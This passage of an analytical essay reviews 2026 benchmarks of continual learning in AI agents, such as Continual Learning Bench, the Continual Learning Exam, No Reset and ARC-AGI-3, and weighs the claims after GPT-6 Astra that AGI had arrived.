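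ACE's result is surprising after its success on AppWorld. The difference probably comes from what the agent has to remember. In AppWorld, general lessons about using the applications stay useful from one task to the next. ACE gained almost nothing in the radio task, where the agent has to remember the exact channels of transmitters that fall silent for long periods. It had the highest score of any system in the software task, where general lessons about the code are useful.

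The average of 25.4% hides large differences between tasks. The totals that Asawa and colleagues report for Sonnet 4.6 with its full history imply these gains:

| Task | Problems | What the agent can discover | Gain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales forecasting | 12 | How sales of groups of products grow in three stores | 71 |
| Database questions | 40 | The layout and formats of the data | 25 |
| Radio monitoring | 90 | Which channels transmitters use, even when silent | 24 |
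| Software repair | 19 | How two code projects are organised | 23 |
| Patient survival | 20 | What affects survival across five studies | 7 |
| Poker | 120 | The habits of three opponents | 3 |

Sales forecasting accounts for almost half of the average, and the other five tasks average only 16%. In the forecasting task, the agent sees one store's sales for the past year and must forecast sales at all three stores. With its history, it can use several years of data from several stores, so much of the gain comes from having more data. The task does test whether the agent keeps the data and combines it sensibly, but it is weaker evidence that the agent becomes a better forecaster.

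Memory can also hurt performance. At poker, Sonnet 4.6 won about 317 big blinds (the larger of the two forced bets) over 120 hands without history. It won 340 with its full history, but only 115 with a notepad. The opponent changes four times during the series, so the model may have wrongly applied its notes about one player to the next.

Agents sometimes failed because they gave too much weight to the latest result. In the sales task, one agent decided after scoring 0.945 that it had overestimated demand for a bed frame in New York, so it forecast flat sales of about 230 a year. Its score fell to 0.936. It then decided that it had underestimated demand, so it forecast 321 sales, rising to 580 in the fifth year. The true growth rate was constant, and the agent had years of evidence about it.

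### Stability and plasticity in the results

Asawa and colleagues split each gain into stability and plasticity. Gain on the first problem after a task's conditions change, such as when a poker agent faces a new opponent, counts as stability because the agent can use only its older knowledge. Gain on the remaining problems counts as plasticity because the agent has by then had feedback under the new conditions.

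Learning was most stable for Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad and most plastic for plain context and Claude Code. ACE and GPT-5.4 with plain context showed almost no stability, which means nearly all their gain came from repeated exposure to the same conditions.

The split is a weaker measure of forgetting than the names of its parts suggest. Each part is weighted by the number of problems it covers, so in a series of 40 problems with one change, even perfect retention would add only a few percentage points of stability. The measure also mixes remembering with transfer, because an agent may remember an earlier study but fail to see that it applies to a new one. In the survival task, one agent had seen evidence about groups of patients in earlier studies. When a later study didn't measure the variables that defined 28 of these groups, the agent decided that the groups didn't apply and gave the same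 estimate for all of them.

A more direct way to test retention is to give an agent an old problem again after a gap. The poker series does this by bringing back two earlier opponents, but Sonnet 4.6 gained so little at poker that its results are little evidence of what it remembered.

### What the benchmark leaves untested

None of the twelve systems changes its model's weights. Asawa and colleagues hope that other researchers will submit systems that do, but until then the benchmark can't settle whether Sutton and Javed are right that learning should change the weights. *Measuring the Limits of Continual Learning for LLMs* introduces ImprintBench, a benchmark motivated by the question of whether systems that use weight updates, retrieval, memory or long contexts have really absorbed new information. A system that had absorbed it would, for example, give up outdated beliefs and bring up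 a fact that is only implicitly relevant.

The results are also getting old. In late November the leaderboard still listed the original twelve systems. The newest used Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026. Snorkel AI's leaderboards for other benchmarks already included GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. These newer models may learn better from their history, but nobody has published a score for them on this test.

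### The Continual Learning Exam

*Continual Learning Exam* (October 2026) is closer to professional work. More than 50 experts wrote its 120 tasks, which cover 89 occupations. Each task has five levels, each a new assignment in the same job. In one task, a team of chip engineers uses an old version of an open-source processor. The agent first finds out which later bug fixes affect the team's chips. It then investigates a faulty counter, adapts the fixes to the old design, checks the result for security and writes a notice of known faults for customers. Later assignments draw on the results of earlier ones.

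An agent passes a level only if its work meets every item on a checklist (27 on average). If it fails, the task ends and the remaining levels also count as failed. The model's weights stay fixed, but the harness can carry notes and skills from one task to the next. Seventeen combinations of model and harness each took the whole exam twice, first with one submission per level, then with the chance to revise and resubmit failed work after feedback that named the category of the failure but not the correct answer.

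The best system, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, passed 42.2% of levels in the first run and 47.7% in the second. In the second run, it completed all five levels in 23.3% of the tasks. Across the seventeen systems, the median improvement between runs was 5.3 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 5 in Claude Code improved most, from 27.0% to 40.2%, and one system got slightly worse.

These completion rates don't separate learning from prior skill. A model that already knew a great deal about processor design could pass all five levels without learning anything from the first four. A fast learner could also fail the first level and have no chance to apply what it had learned to the later ones.

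The median system passed the first level of 62.5% of tasks in the second run but the fifth level of only 8.3%. This drop doesn't show a failure to learn either, because a level counts as passed only if the agent also passed every earlier one, so the rate can't rise from level to level. Counting only the levels it reached, Opus 5 passed 86% of first levels and 66%, 69%, 85% and 70% of the second to fifth. These rates show no clear trend, and a trend would be hard to interpret because later levels have longer checklists, while the tasks that an agent is still working on by then are probably the ones that suit it.

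The improvement between runs comes closer to measuring learning, because the agent can use the feedback. But a second attempt helps even without feedback, since a model that passes a level 40% of the time will sometimes pass on the second try by luck. The exam's designers say that measuring the effect of retained knowledge would require another run in which the harness resets before each task.

The completion rates are also uncertain because an AI evaluator grades the work. In a sample, it agreed with human graders on 96.9% of checklist items. If its errors were independent, it would mark all 27 items of a typical level correctly only about 43% of the time. The errors probably cluster, and many would not change whether a level passes. But one wrong mark can fail perfect work and end the task, so the completion rates may understate what the agents can do.

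The choice of harness had a large effect. With the same six models, the Hermes-Agent harness averaged 28.2% of levels in the second run, while the OpenClaw harness averaged 16.8%. Hermes-Agent may be better at retaining lessons or just better at getting work done, and distinguishing the two would require the missing reset run.

*Continual Learning Exam* also proposes five tiers of continual learning, each of which includes the abilities of the ones before it:

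| Tier | What the agent can do |
|---|---|
| T1 | Learn by fixed rules about what to keep, when to update and how to reuse it |
| T2 | Make these decisions itself within one family of tasks |
| T3 | Adapt its way of learning to unfamiliar fields while keeping what it knows |
| T4 | Design its own investigations of a research problem that people set |
| T5 | Choose which research problems to pursue |

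The exam's designers place the memory features of current agents at T1, with signs of T2. T3 comes closest to "general-purpose" in the learning sense, although it sets no standard for how quickly the agent must learn. It is doubtful that the tiers build on one another. By late 2026, AI systems had solved open mathematical problems that people gave them, which resembles much of T4, but nobody had shown that they met T3's requirements.

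### Do agents need to write skills down?

*ContinualSkillBench* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) directly tested the value of skill files. It has 100 tasks in each of five fields (law, finance, healthcare, office work and mathematics), ordered so that earlier tasks could prepare the agent for later ones. After each task, the agent received feedback and could write or revise a skill file. Working through the tasks in sequence improved the score in 14 of 15 combinations of model and field, counting only tasks on which the agent gave valid answers both with and without this experience.

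To separate the effect of the skill files from that of the rest of the history, Guan and colleagues ran two of the models in three fields without letting them write skill files. The average score was 0.469 with a reset before every task, 0.585 with the history alone and 0.582 with both. On the scale used by Continual Learning Bench, the history alone gave a gain of about 22%, close to the best result on that benchmark. The skill files added nothing on average. They helped with tasks that required an exact answer but usually made answers to open-ended questions worse. Guan and colleagues suggest that the files tie the agent too closely to its earlier solutions.

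Some of the improvement may come from learning to write answers in the format the grader accepts. In healthcare, GPT-5.3-Codex got 32% of the exact-answer questions right without experience and 86% with it. It is unlikely to have learned that much medicine from fewer than 100 tasks. Learning the format is also useful at work, but it is a smaller achievement than learning the profession.

*EmbodiedCLBench* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on household chores in a simulated home. An agent first does two simple chores, such as putting a cup on a table, and then attempts a longer one that combines similar actions. At each step it sees a picture and chooses from a list of actions. Averaged over eight combinations of model and harness, agents completed 8% of the longer chores without practice, 35% with the full record of the simple chores in context, and 30% with only a written summary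 of what they had learned. Neither form of memory was consistently better than the other.

Most of this benefit came from a single practice chore, and further chores gave no consistent improvement, probably because the agents mainly learned the rules of the simulation. To pick up a cup, an agent has to walk to it and look at it first, and it can waste only three steps before it fails. One example is enough to teach these rules. Huang and colleagues found that experienced agents chose fewer impossible actions, which fits this explanation.

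### A faster start but a similar result

In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (November 2026), Qin, Deng and colleagues found that experience can make an agent faster without improving its final work. They gave five agents series of three to five machine-learning problems, with 30 minutes for each problem. In one condition an agent kept its session and files between problems, and in the other it started afresh each time. After each run, Qin and colleagues scored every solution and recorded the best score the agent had reached at each moment. They then averaged this best score over the 30 minutes, so both better solutions and earlier ones raised the result.

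Suppose two agents both reach a score of 0.8 and stay there, one after 9 minutes and the other after 15. If their scores count as zero until then, their averages over 30 minutes are 0.8 × 21/30 = 0.56 and 0.8 × 15/30 = 0.40. The first agent's average is 0.16 higher, although the two final solutions are equally good.

All five agents did better on the time-based measure when they kept their experience, by between 3.0 points (GPT-5.4) and 21.3 (Kimi K3). But only Sonnet 4.6 clearly ended with better solutions, by 7.6 points. The other four finished between 0.9 points worse and 0.4 better. Experienced agents led by an average of 24 points a quarter of the way through, and by 1.2 at the end. They led because they produced a first working solution sooner, and in some cases a better one. When Qin and colleagues corrected for the timing and quality of the first solution, no agent kept an advantage.

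Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had the best scores from a fresh start, and they were the two agents whose final solutions got slightly worse with experience. They may have had less to learn from problems they could already solve well in half an hour. This is a reason to test the newest models on knowledge they cannot have, as Continual Learning Bench tries to do.

Qin and colleagues also replaced the saved session with short written lessons from either earlier problems in the same series or an unrelated series. For Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the unrelated lessons improved the final solutions about as much as the relevant ones. The agents may have benefited more from general advice about running experiments than from specific discoveries. But the evidence is limited because each series was short and the researchers ran most comparisons only once.

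### Ordinary work in one long session

The benchmarks above group related tasks, most of them to reward learning. At work, though, much of an agent's history may not help with its next task. *No Reset* (Froger, Bettini and colleagues, 2026), a study mostly by researchers at Meta, took problems from two existing benchmarks and had agents solve up to 20 personal-assistant tasks or 40 software problems in one session. It compared each result with an attempt at the same problem in a fresh session.

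On average, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did about as well as in fresh sessions, while DeepSeek V4 Pro lost 5.9 percentage points. All three wrote 20–60% less. In the software tasks, they looked at fewer files because they already had information about the code. Results also became less consistent. GPT-5.4's average on the software tasks hardly changed, but the share it solved in all three attempts fell by 7.6 points.

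Agents sometimes repeated a mistake by reusing saved work. In one session, an agent wrote a script that fetched a user's contacts ten at a time and stopped at 130, then reused it in later tasks without checking whether there were more. Across 1,574 runs, agents succeeded 77.2% of the time with scripts that had a fixed limit like this, and 86.7% of the time with scripts that checked for a complete result.

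When Froger and colleagues let the software agents keep up to 900,000 tokens of history instead of summarising it at about 200,000, every model did worse than in fresh sessions. GPT-5.4 lost 4.3 points, Opus 4.6 lost 7.1 and DeepSeek V4 Pro lost 15.1. This seems to contradict the success of plain context on Continual Learning Bench. The most likely explanation is that the history in that benchmark contains facts the agent needs, such as the meaning of a column, whereas most of the history in these sessions concerns other problems and distracts the agent. These sessions were also extremely long.

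How much experience helps therefore depends on how closely the tasks are related. Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues object in *AGENTCL* that recent tests often use naive series of tasks, with little analysis of how the tasks are connected. According to Qin and colleagues, the AGENTCL benchmark uses controlled series of coding, research and reasoning tasks to test both memory and the ability to combine lessons from different tasks.

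Froger and colleagues also found that developers can train a model to handle its history better. They used reinforcement learning to train two versions of a model with 30 billion weights on personal-assistant tasks, one on single tasks and the other in long sessions. On the software problems, which were not part of this training, the version trained on single tasks did 21.9 points worse in a long session than in fresh ones, compared with 6.0 points worse for the version trained in long sessions. This supports Amodei's suggestion that models handle long contexts badly partly because developers train them on short ones. It also complicates the choice between notes and weights, because changing the weights before release made the model better at using its experience afterwards.

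### No human scores for comparison

All these results compare agents with one another or with themselves, so they don't show whether an agent learns as well as a person would. Snorkel AI is still working on human scores for some of the tasks in Continual Learning Bench.

Without them, a gain of 25% is hard to judge, because 100% is often out of reach. In the software task, an agent gets the maximum score only if it fixes every bug with its first command, before it has looked at the code. A programmer who knew the code by heart and needed ten commands per bug would score 0.775. Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.37 without history, and going from there to 0.775 would be a gain of 64%, compared with the model's 23%. But nobody knows whether a real programmer would reach that score within 19 bugs.

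Human gain is also harder to measure, because researchers can't reset a person's memory. To compare people with and without history on the database task, they would need 40 beginners to answer one question each and others to answer all 40 in order. The result would still cover only a few hours of learning, whereas Patel's editors improved over months. The longest of these tests is the Continual Learning Exam, on which Opus 5 spent 59 hours in its second run, or about a week and a half of full-time work. Nobody has yet repeated that run with resets.

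## March to December 2026: ARC-AGI-3 and the claim that general AI has arrived

In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet and Mike Knoop founded, released ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small computer games that come without instructions. The test has human scores and measures something close to Chollet's idea of intelligence. The leading models scored below 1%. In September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%, and that week OpenAI's president and the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia both said AGI was here.

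### Games without instructions

Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares. The player can press a few keys and, in some games, click on a square, but nobody explains what the controls do or how to win. In one game, one key rotates a bucket, another dips it in paint, and the aim is to reproduce a pattern in the top left corner. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The designers avoided words, numbers and familiar symbols so that general knowledge would help little.

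As *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the test, explains, an agent's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. If the median person completes a level in h actions and the agent takes a, then

level score = (h/a)²

An agent that needs 40 actions on a level where people need 20 scores 25%. At 100 actions it scores 4%, and the software then stops it. An agent that uses fewer actions than people do gets a small bonus, which can offset slower levels in the same game, but no game's score can exceed 100%. Later levels count for more, with the sixth weighted six times as heavily as the first. Only moves in the game count as actions, so an agent can reason for any length of time between them.

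The foundation tested each game on about ten members of the public and kept it only if at least two of them finished it. This is what the foundation means when it calls the games 100% solvable by humans. A typical person would score much less than 100%. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that people played the 25 public games 342 times and finished the whole game in only 145 of those attempts, or 42%. The median for each level leaves out everyone who got stuck on it, so an agent that matched the median on every level would have done better than most of the people tested.

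### How the earlier models failed

At launch, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.40%, GPT-5.4 0.20% and Grok 4.20 0.10%. The first level of a six-level game is worth 1/21 of the game's score. Opus 4.6's score is about what an agent would get if it matched people on the first level of one game in ten and completed nothing else.

GPT-5.5 (0.43%) and Opus 4.7 (0.18%) did no better. ARC Prize reviewed 160 recordings of their play and reasoning for *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Most often, a model identified what a key did but never worked out how to use it to win. In the paint game, Opus 4.7 had identified by its fourth move that one key rotated the bucket and by its sixth that another dipped it, but it never combined the two. The models also mistook the games for ones from their training. GPT-5.5, for instance, treated one as the arcade game Breakout.

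Another kind of failure, more directly about learning, is not correcting a mistaken assumption. Opus 4.7 completed the first level of one game in 37 actions despite wrongly assuming that a click teleported its character, because the level was easy. The second level required it to push objects and match shapes, but Opus kept using a version of its mistaken theory and never recovered. Agents in Continual Learning Bench likewise failed to correct early mistakes about a database.

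The games' format was probably not the main obstacle. A harness from researchers at Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score on a version of one public game from 0% to 97.1%, so the model could evidently read the grid and use the controls. On another game, it scored 0% with or without the harness. The foundation concludes that such harnesses mostly contain their designers' strategies, which work only on games that suit them.

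*ARC-AGI-3* also argues that reasoning models succeed in fields that their training covered well and where a computer can check exactly whether an answer is right, whereas people can reason about things they know nothing about. The foundation gave this difference as a main reason why the models of early 2026 fell short of AGI.

### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

Six months after the launch, Astra did very well on games that gave it almost no chance to use what it knew. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results with two harnesses. In the standard one, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write for itself and loses the reasoning behind each move. The other preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and compacts the history when it gets long.

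| Reasoning effort | Own notes only (%) | Hidden reasoning preserved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| Very high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

Even 62.7% is far above GPT-5.5's 0.43%. With its reasoning preserved and at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The foundation found that once a leading model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. The foundation had expected AI to need much more exploration than people even after it could finish the games.

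Astra took unusually precise notes, using a shorthand it invented for each game, such as "P=(24,20), empty, facing west" for its position, what it was carrying and its direction. In a separate trial where it could also run code, Astra wrote software for each game. For a maze with guards, it started with a program that found routes, added the rules of combat, then modelled the guards' patrols and checked its predictions against what happened.

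Astra was less cost-efficient than the human players. The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 per game. The foundation paid its human players about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

Both columns of the table use the same weights, so the difference comes from what the harness lets the model keep. At low effort, preserving the reasoning raised the score from 17.5% to 98.0%. Presumably a model that loses its reasoning has to work out again whatever it didn't write down. On games that Astra solved both with and without preserved reasoning, it used 49% fewer tokens when it kept its reasoning.

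This is strong evidence for Nathan Lambert's view that much of the problem lies in the system around the model. It also shows the limits of the test that Xu and colleagues proposed. Astra worked out the rules of nearly all the games and used them to win, but it would retain nothing from the games without its notes and saved reasoning.

The higher score is the fairer comparison with people, because a human player also remembers what she was thinking a moment ago. But the lower score may be a better guide to performance on jobs that last for months, where an agent has to rely largely on what it wrote down.

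### Learning that lasts for minutes

People who finished a game typically took about eight minutes. Astra had to carry what it learned from one level to the next, but it didn't have to retain anything after the game ended, so the test can't measure whether Astra would forget it later. Unlike in most work, the same action in the same situation always has the same result, and the game shows when the player has completed a level. Patel's editors, by contrast, have to judge for themselves whether a cut was good, for an audience whose tastes change.

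Researchers could test whether Astra's learning lasts by having it play many games in a row, then giving it the early ones again weeks later and comparing it with a copy that had never played them. Patel later proposed the speed of mastering an unfamiliar video game as a measure. Astra had already overtaken the median person by that measure on small games, but Patel still did not think GPT-6 could be his video editor.

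Some of Astra's skill may also come from its engineers' preparation, as in Chollet's example of chess. Developers can't train a model on the answers to the 110 games that the foundation keeps private, but they could generate thousands of similar games and train on those. The foundation believes that something like this happened, perhaps unintentionally, with its earlier puzzles. Gemini 3 used the puzzles' numbering of colours in its reasoning even though nobody had told it the numbering. The designers of ARC-AGI-3 made the private games unlike the public ones, which makes such preparation harder but not impossible.

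### The claims of Brockman and Huang

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, first said in March 2026, months before Astra, that AGI had arrived. According to Kahn (2026) in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'*, the podcaster Lex Fridman had asked him when an AI could start a technology company and build it to a value of $1 billion. Huang said it already could, and added that Fridman hadn't said the company must keep that value forever. Later in the interview, he put the odds of 100,000 AI agents building Nvidia at zero.

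OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said when the company released Astra on 3 September that he personally thought it had reached AGI, but he left others to decide whether Astra qualified. He ended a briefing for reporters with the words "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). According to Fortune (2026), he told reporters that AGI had come in bits and pieces instead of the single moment he once expected, and linked it to Astra's ability to operate ordinary software.

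Three days later Huang wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) noted that he gave no definition this time. Nvidia had sold OpenAI the chips for training Astra and had invested $30 billion in the company that February. This financial interest is a reason to want evidence from someone else, though Huang could still be right. On the day of Huang's post, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published an essay in which he called for extreme caution and said he expected voluntary slowdowns to become common.

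It is less clear what Brockman meant by AGI. OpenAI has defined it both as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work and as AI that is generally smarter than people. The Next Web says Brockman used the second definition. But in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the release, he called AGI a blurry idea that people define for themselves.

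The interviewer suggested that real AGI might require a model that learns continuously. Brockman agreed that what matters is whether a system can learn from its user and adapt to their needs. But he said it was a detail whether the memory was in the weights, a notepad or somewhere else. He said notes had gone "unreasonably far", and that two years earlier people would have expected to need very long contexts instead.

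So Brockman's informal standard includes learning, and he disagrees with Sutton only about where it has to happen. Astra's scores support his view for learning that lasts minutes. He offered no measurement of how well Astra adapts to a user over longer periods. He said that many of the skill files OpenAI had carefully written for its earlier models now make Astra perform worse, because it finds better methods by itself. This suggests that an agent's old notes can hurt its performance when its weights improve, and that someone, or the agent itself, has to keep checking them.

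Before Brockman's announcement, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", though he also said it was "sort of" here or at least close, Information Age reported.

### Which tests would settle it

ARC Prize did not call Astra AGI, although Astra had beaten its test. Mike Knoop wrote that there wasn't enough evidence yet. The foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. Astra learned the games more efficiently than most people, but the games are a small sample of one kind of skill, and the foundation had said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI. Astra's result did undermine part of the argument the foundation made in March. Astra mastered games designed to exclude prior knowledge, so it doesn't seem to depend on knowledge of a field as closely as the foundation thought. The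 other half of the argument, about exact feedback, still stands because the games provide that feedback.

The AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on the subject, responded on 10 September by comparing Astra with the tests that researchers have proposed. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) concludes that there is no generally accepted test, and that some of the abilities proposed as part of general intelligence remain untested in Astra. The comparison has to rely on results from earlier GPT models for Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass as a person in conversation. Other proposals include Steve Wozniak's coffee test, in which a machine has to make coffee in a kitchen it has never seen, and Nils Nilsson's employment test, in which machines have to do the jobs that people do for pay. Nilsson's test is close to Patel's standard.

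Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, answered Huang with a list of ten tasks. He had drawn it up with Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, for a bet about what AI would be able to do by the end of 2027. They agreed that success at eight of the ten would be strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. The tasks include following the plot of a new film, learning a new video game within hours, writing legal briefs without inventing cases, and translating mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check. The list also includes writing books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and screenplays worthy of an Oscar, and making discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize.

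Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* objects that several of these tasks look more like tests of superintelligence. The objection is fair, because a system that did all seven other tasks would still need to do one of the prizewinning ones to reach eight, which hardly any person could do. The list also mostly tests what a system can do. Only the video game task directly tests how fast it learns, and a model could reach eight without remembering anything from one day to the next.

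Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that he would eat his hat if Astra didn't fail at something trivial for an eight-year-old. He is probably right, but such failures alone are weak evidence about general intelligence, since Astra can easily do many things that an eight-year-old can't. Google DeepMind has proposed a stricter form of Walsh's standard. Kahn reports that its researchers divide intelligence into ten faculties, including memory and learning, and require an AI to match the median adult in every one. By this standard, a system that learned poorly over long periods would not be AGI, however good it was at everything else.

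### The scholarly case that AGI is already here

Some academics had argued well before Astra that AI had reached human-level intelligence. Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, who work in philosophy, linguistics and computer science, made this case in a February 2026 comment in *Nature*. They say general intelligence requires breadth across many fields and real competence within them. They argue that it doesn't require perfection, mastery of everything or a humanlike way of thinking, because we don't demand these of one another. Erika Johnson summarises the comment for the University of California.

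They then sorted the evidence into three tiers. The first is ordinary conversation and literacy, the second is expert work such as olympiad medals and doctoral-level problems, and the third is revolutionary scientific discovery. They judged that the models of early 2026 had reached the first two. They concluded that if individual people are generally intelligent, so are the models, since few people reach the third tier.

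They also considered the objection that models need far more examples than children do. They replied, in a passage a reader quotes in the discussion under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays just as well as one who took one year. The two are equally good at chess, but on Chollet's definition the one who needed a year is more intelligent if both started with the same knowledge and practised equally hard. An employer with a new kind of work would also rather hire the faster learner. The reply therefore supports the claim that models are general in the breadth of what they can do, but doesn't address how efficiently they learn.

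The philosopher Tim Maudlin raised a different objection in the same discussion. In principle, a gigantic table listing a good answer to every possible question would pass any typed test, and nobody would call the table intelligent. He infers that behaviour alone can't establish intelligence, and that it matters how a system produces its answers. The argument shows that good answers don't logically guarantee intelligence, but it is weaker against Astra's results, because Astra's developers could not have stored the right moves for private games they had never seen.

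Marcus and his colleagues Quattrociocchi and Capraro replied to the *Nature* comment in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. They argue that the comment weakens the original meaning of AGI, which emphasised flexibility in new situations over success on known tests. One of the earliest definitions supports them. It appeared in a book by the AGI pioneer Ben Goertzel and included the ability "to learn to solve new problems" that a system didn't know about when it was created. But the definition doesn't require the learning to last or to change the weights, so Astra's performance on unfamiliar games counts towards it. Goertzel himself wasn't persuaded by Astra. He told Musser that it only did faster what he could do himself, and that it lacked a creative spark.

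### LeCun's objection to "general"

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, thinks the whole debate has the wrong goal. He has long pointed out that a 17-year-old can learn to drive in about 20 hours, while it is hard to build machines that learn physical skills so quickly. He sees this as a sign that language models lack something basic. Chen and colleagues would answer that motor skills are separate from intelligence, citing Stephen Hawking, who worked almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. That addresses the objection about bodies, but LeCun's example is also about how little practice the teenager needs. ARC-AGI-3 tests learning from little practice only in a simplified, turn-based world.

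LeCun's other argument is that no intelligence is general, including ours. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, which he co-wrote, point out that Magnus Carlsen, whom ordinary computer programs beat easily, seems brilliant at chess only because other people are so bad at it. They think people are good at what evolution prepared them for and feel general because they can't see what they are missing.

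Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had objected to this argument in late 2025, and Elon Musk agreed with him. In their view, the brain is general because it could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has unlimited time or memory, and that under real limits people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

They also appeal to the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that no learning method beats any other when averaged over all possible problems. This rules out a method that is best at everything. But most of those problems have no pattern to learn, whereas the tasks people care about have a lot in common. A model that has learned to write software from text can use some of the same knowledge to do mathematics. The theorem therefore allows a system to be good at a very wide range of useful tasks, which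 is all that the breadth sense of "general-purpose" requires.

Goldfeder and colleagues propose to replace AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", a system that can learn to outdo people at anything people do and can also learn useful tasks that people can't. They would measure it by how fast it acquires new skills. They acknowledge that this is close to Chollet's definition, but they object to the word "general" and to using people as the yardstick. Their position changes the dispute over continual learning less than it seems to, because they care about the same ability as Patel does, and Astra's rapid learning of unfamiliar games counts as progress by their measure too.

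They are less convincing when they argue that language models are the wrong way to get there. LeCun reasons that if a model has a chance e of making an error at each token, its chance of getting n tokens right is (1 − e)ⁿ. With e = 0.001 and n = 10,000, this is about 1 in 22,000. The formula assumes that an error can never be corrected. But a model can notice a mistake, go back and try something else. Without that ability, the mathematical results of 2026 would have been practically impossible.

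### The proofs as evidence

In September 2026 an internal OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, by proving that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Other major proofs by AI followed in the autumn. These results go far beyond the models' training data and rule out the view that language models can only repeat what they have read.

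The later proofs also make part of what Quattrociocchi and colleagues wrote out of date. The AI proofs they discussed earlier in the year were for problems from a list by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and they noted that some of these had stayed open because few people had tried them. Many people had tried to solve the Navier–Stokes problem. They also said that the earlier proofs came from rapidly searching and recombining existing techniques. That may be partly true of the later proofs, but human mathematicians also build on existing techniques, and a combination that experts had missed for decades is a discovery by any ordinary standard. Such work arguably belongs in Chen and colleagues' third tier, which they had not required for general intelligence.

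The proof is weaker as evidence about Astra. The AGI Society points out that a more capable internal model found it, while Astra helped put it into a form that a computer could check. Abilities spread across several systems don't show that any one of them is general. Mathematics also fits ARC Prize's March account of where reasoning models succeed, because training covers the subject well and a computer can check the answers.

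The proof also doesn't show that the model learns efficiently. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026), about 10,000 agents found it in 88 hours. If all of them worked the whole time, they spent 880,000 hours, or about 440 years of full-time work for one person. There is no human figure for comparison, because people had spent a great many years on the problem without solving it.

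The proof's implications for the dispute over weights depend on how the agents kept track of their progress. If the weights stayed fixed, contexts and notes were enough for one of the hardest problems in mathematics, and Sutton's claim that real learning must change the weights would look much less important in practice. If OpenAI trained the model further during the search, the proof would count partly in Sutton's favour. Either way, the proof would not show what the model gained from the experience. A mathematician who had solved Navier–Stokes would probably be better at the next problem about fluids. To show the same of the model, OpenAI would have to test it on such a problem with and without what it had kept from the first search.
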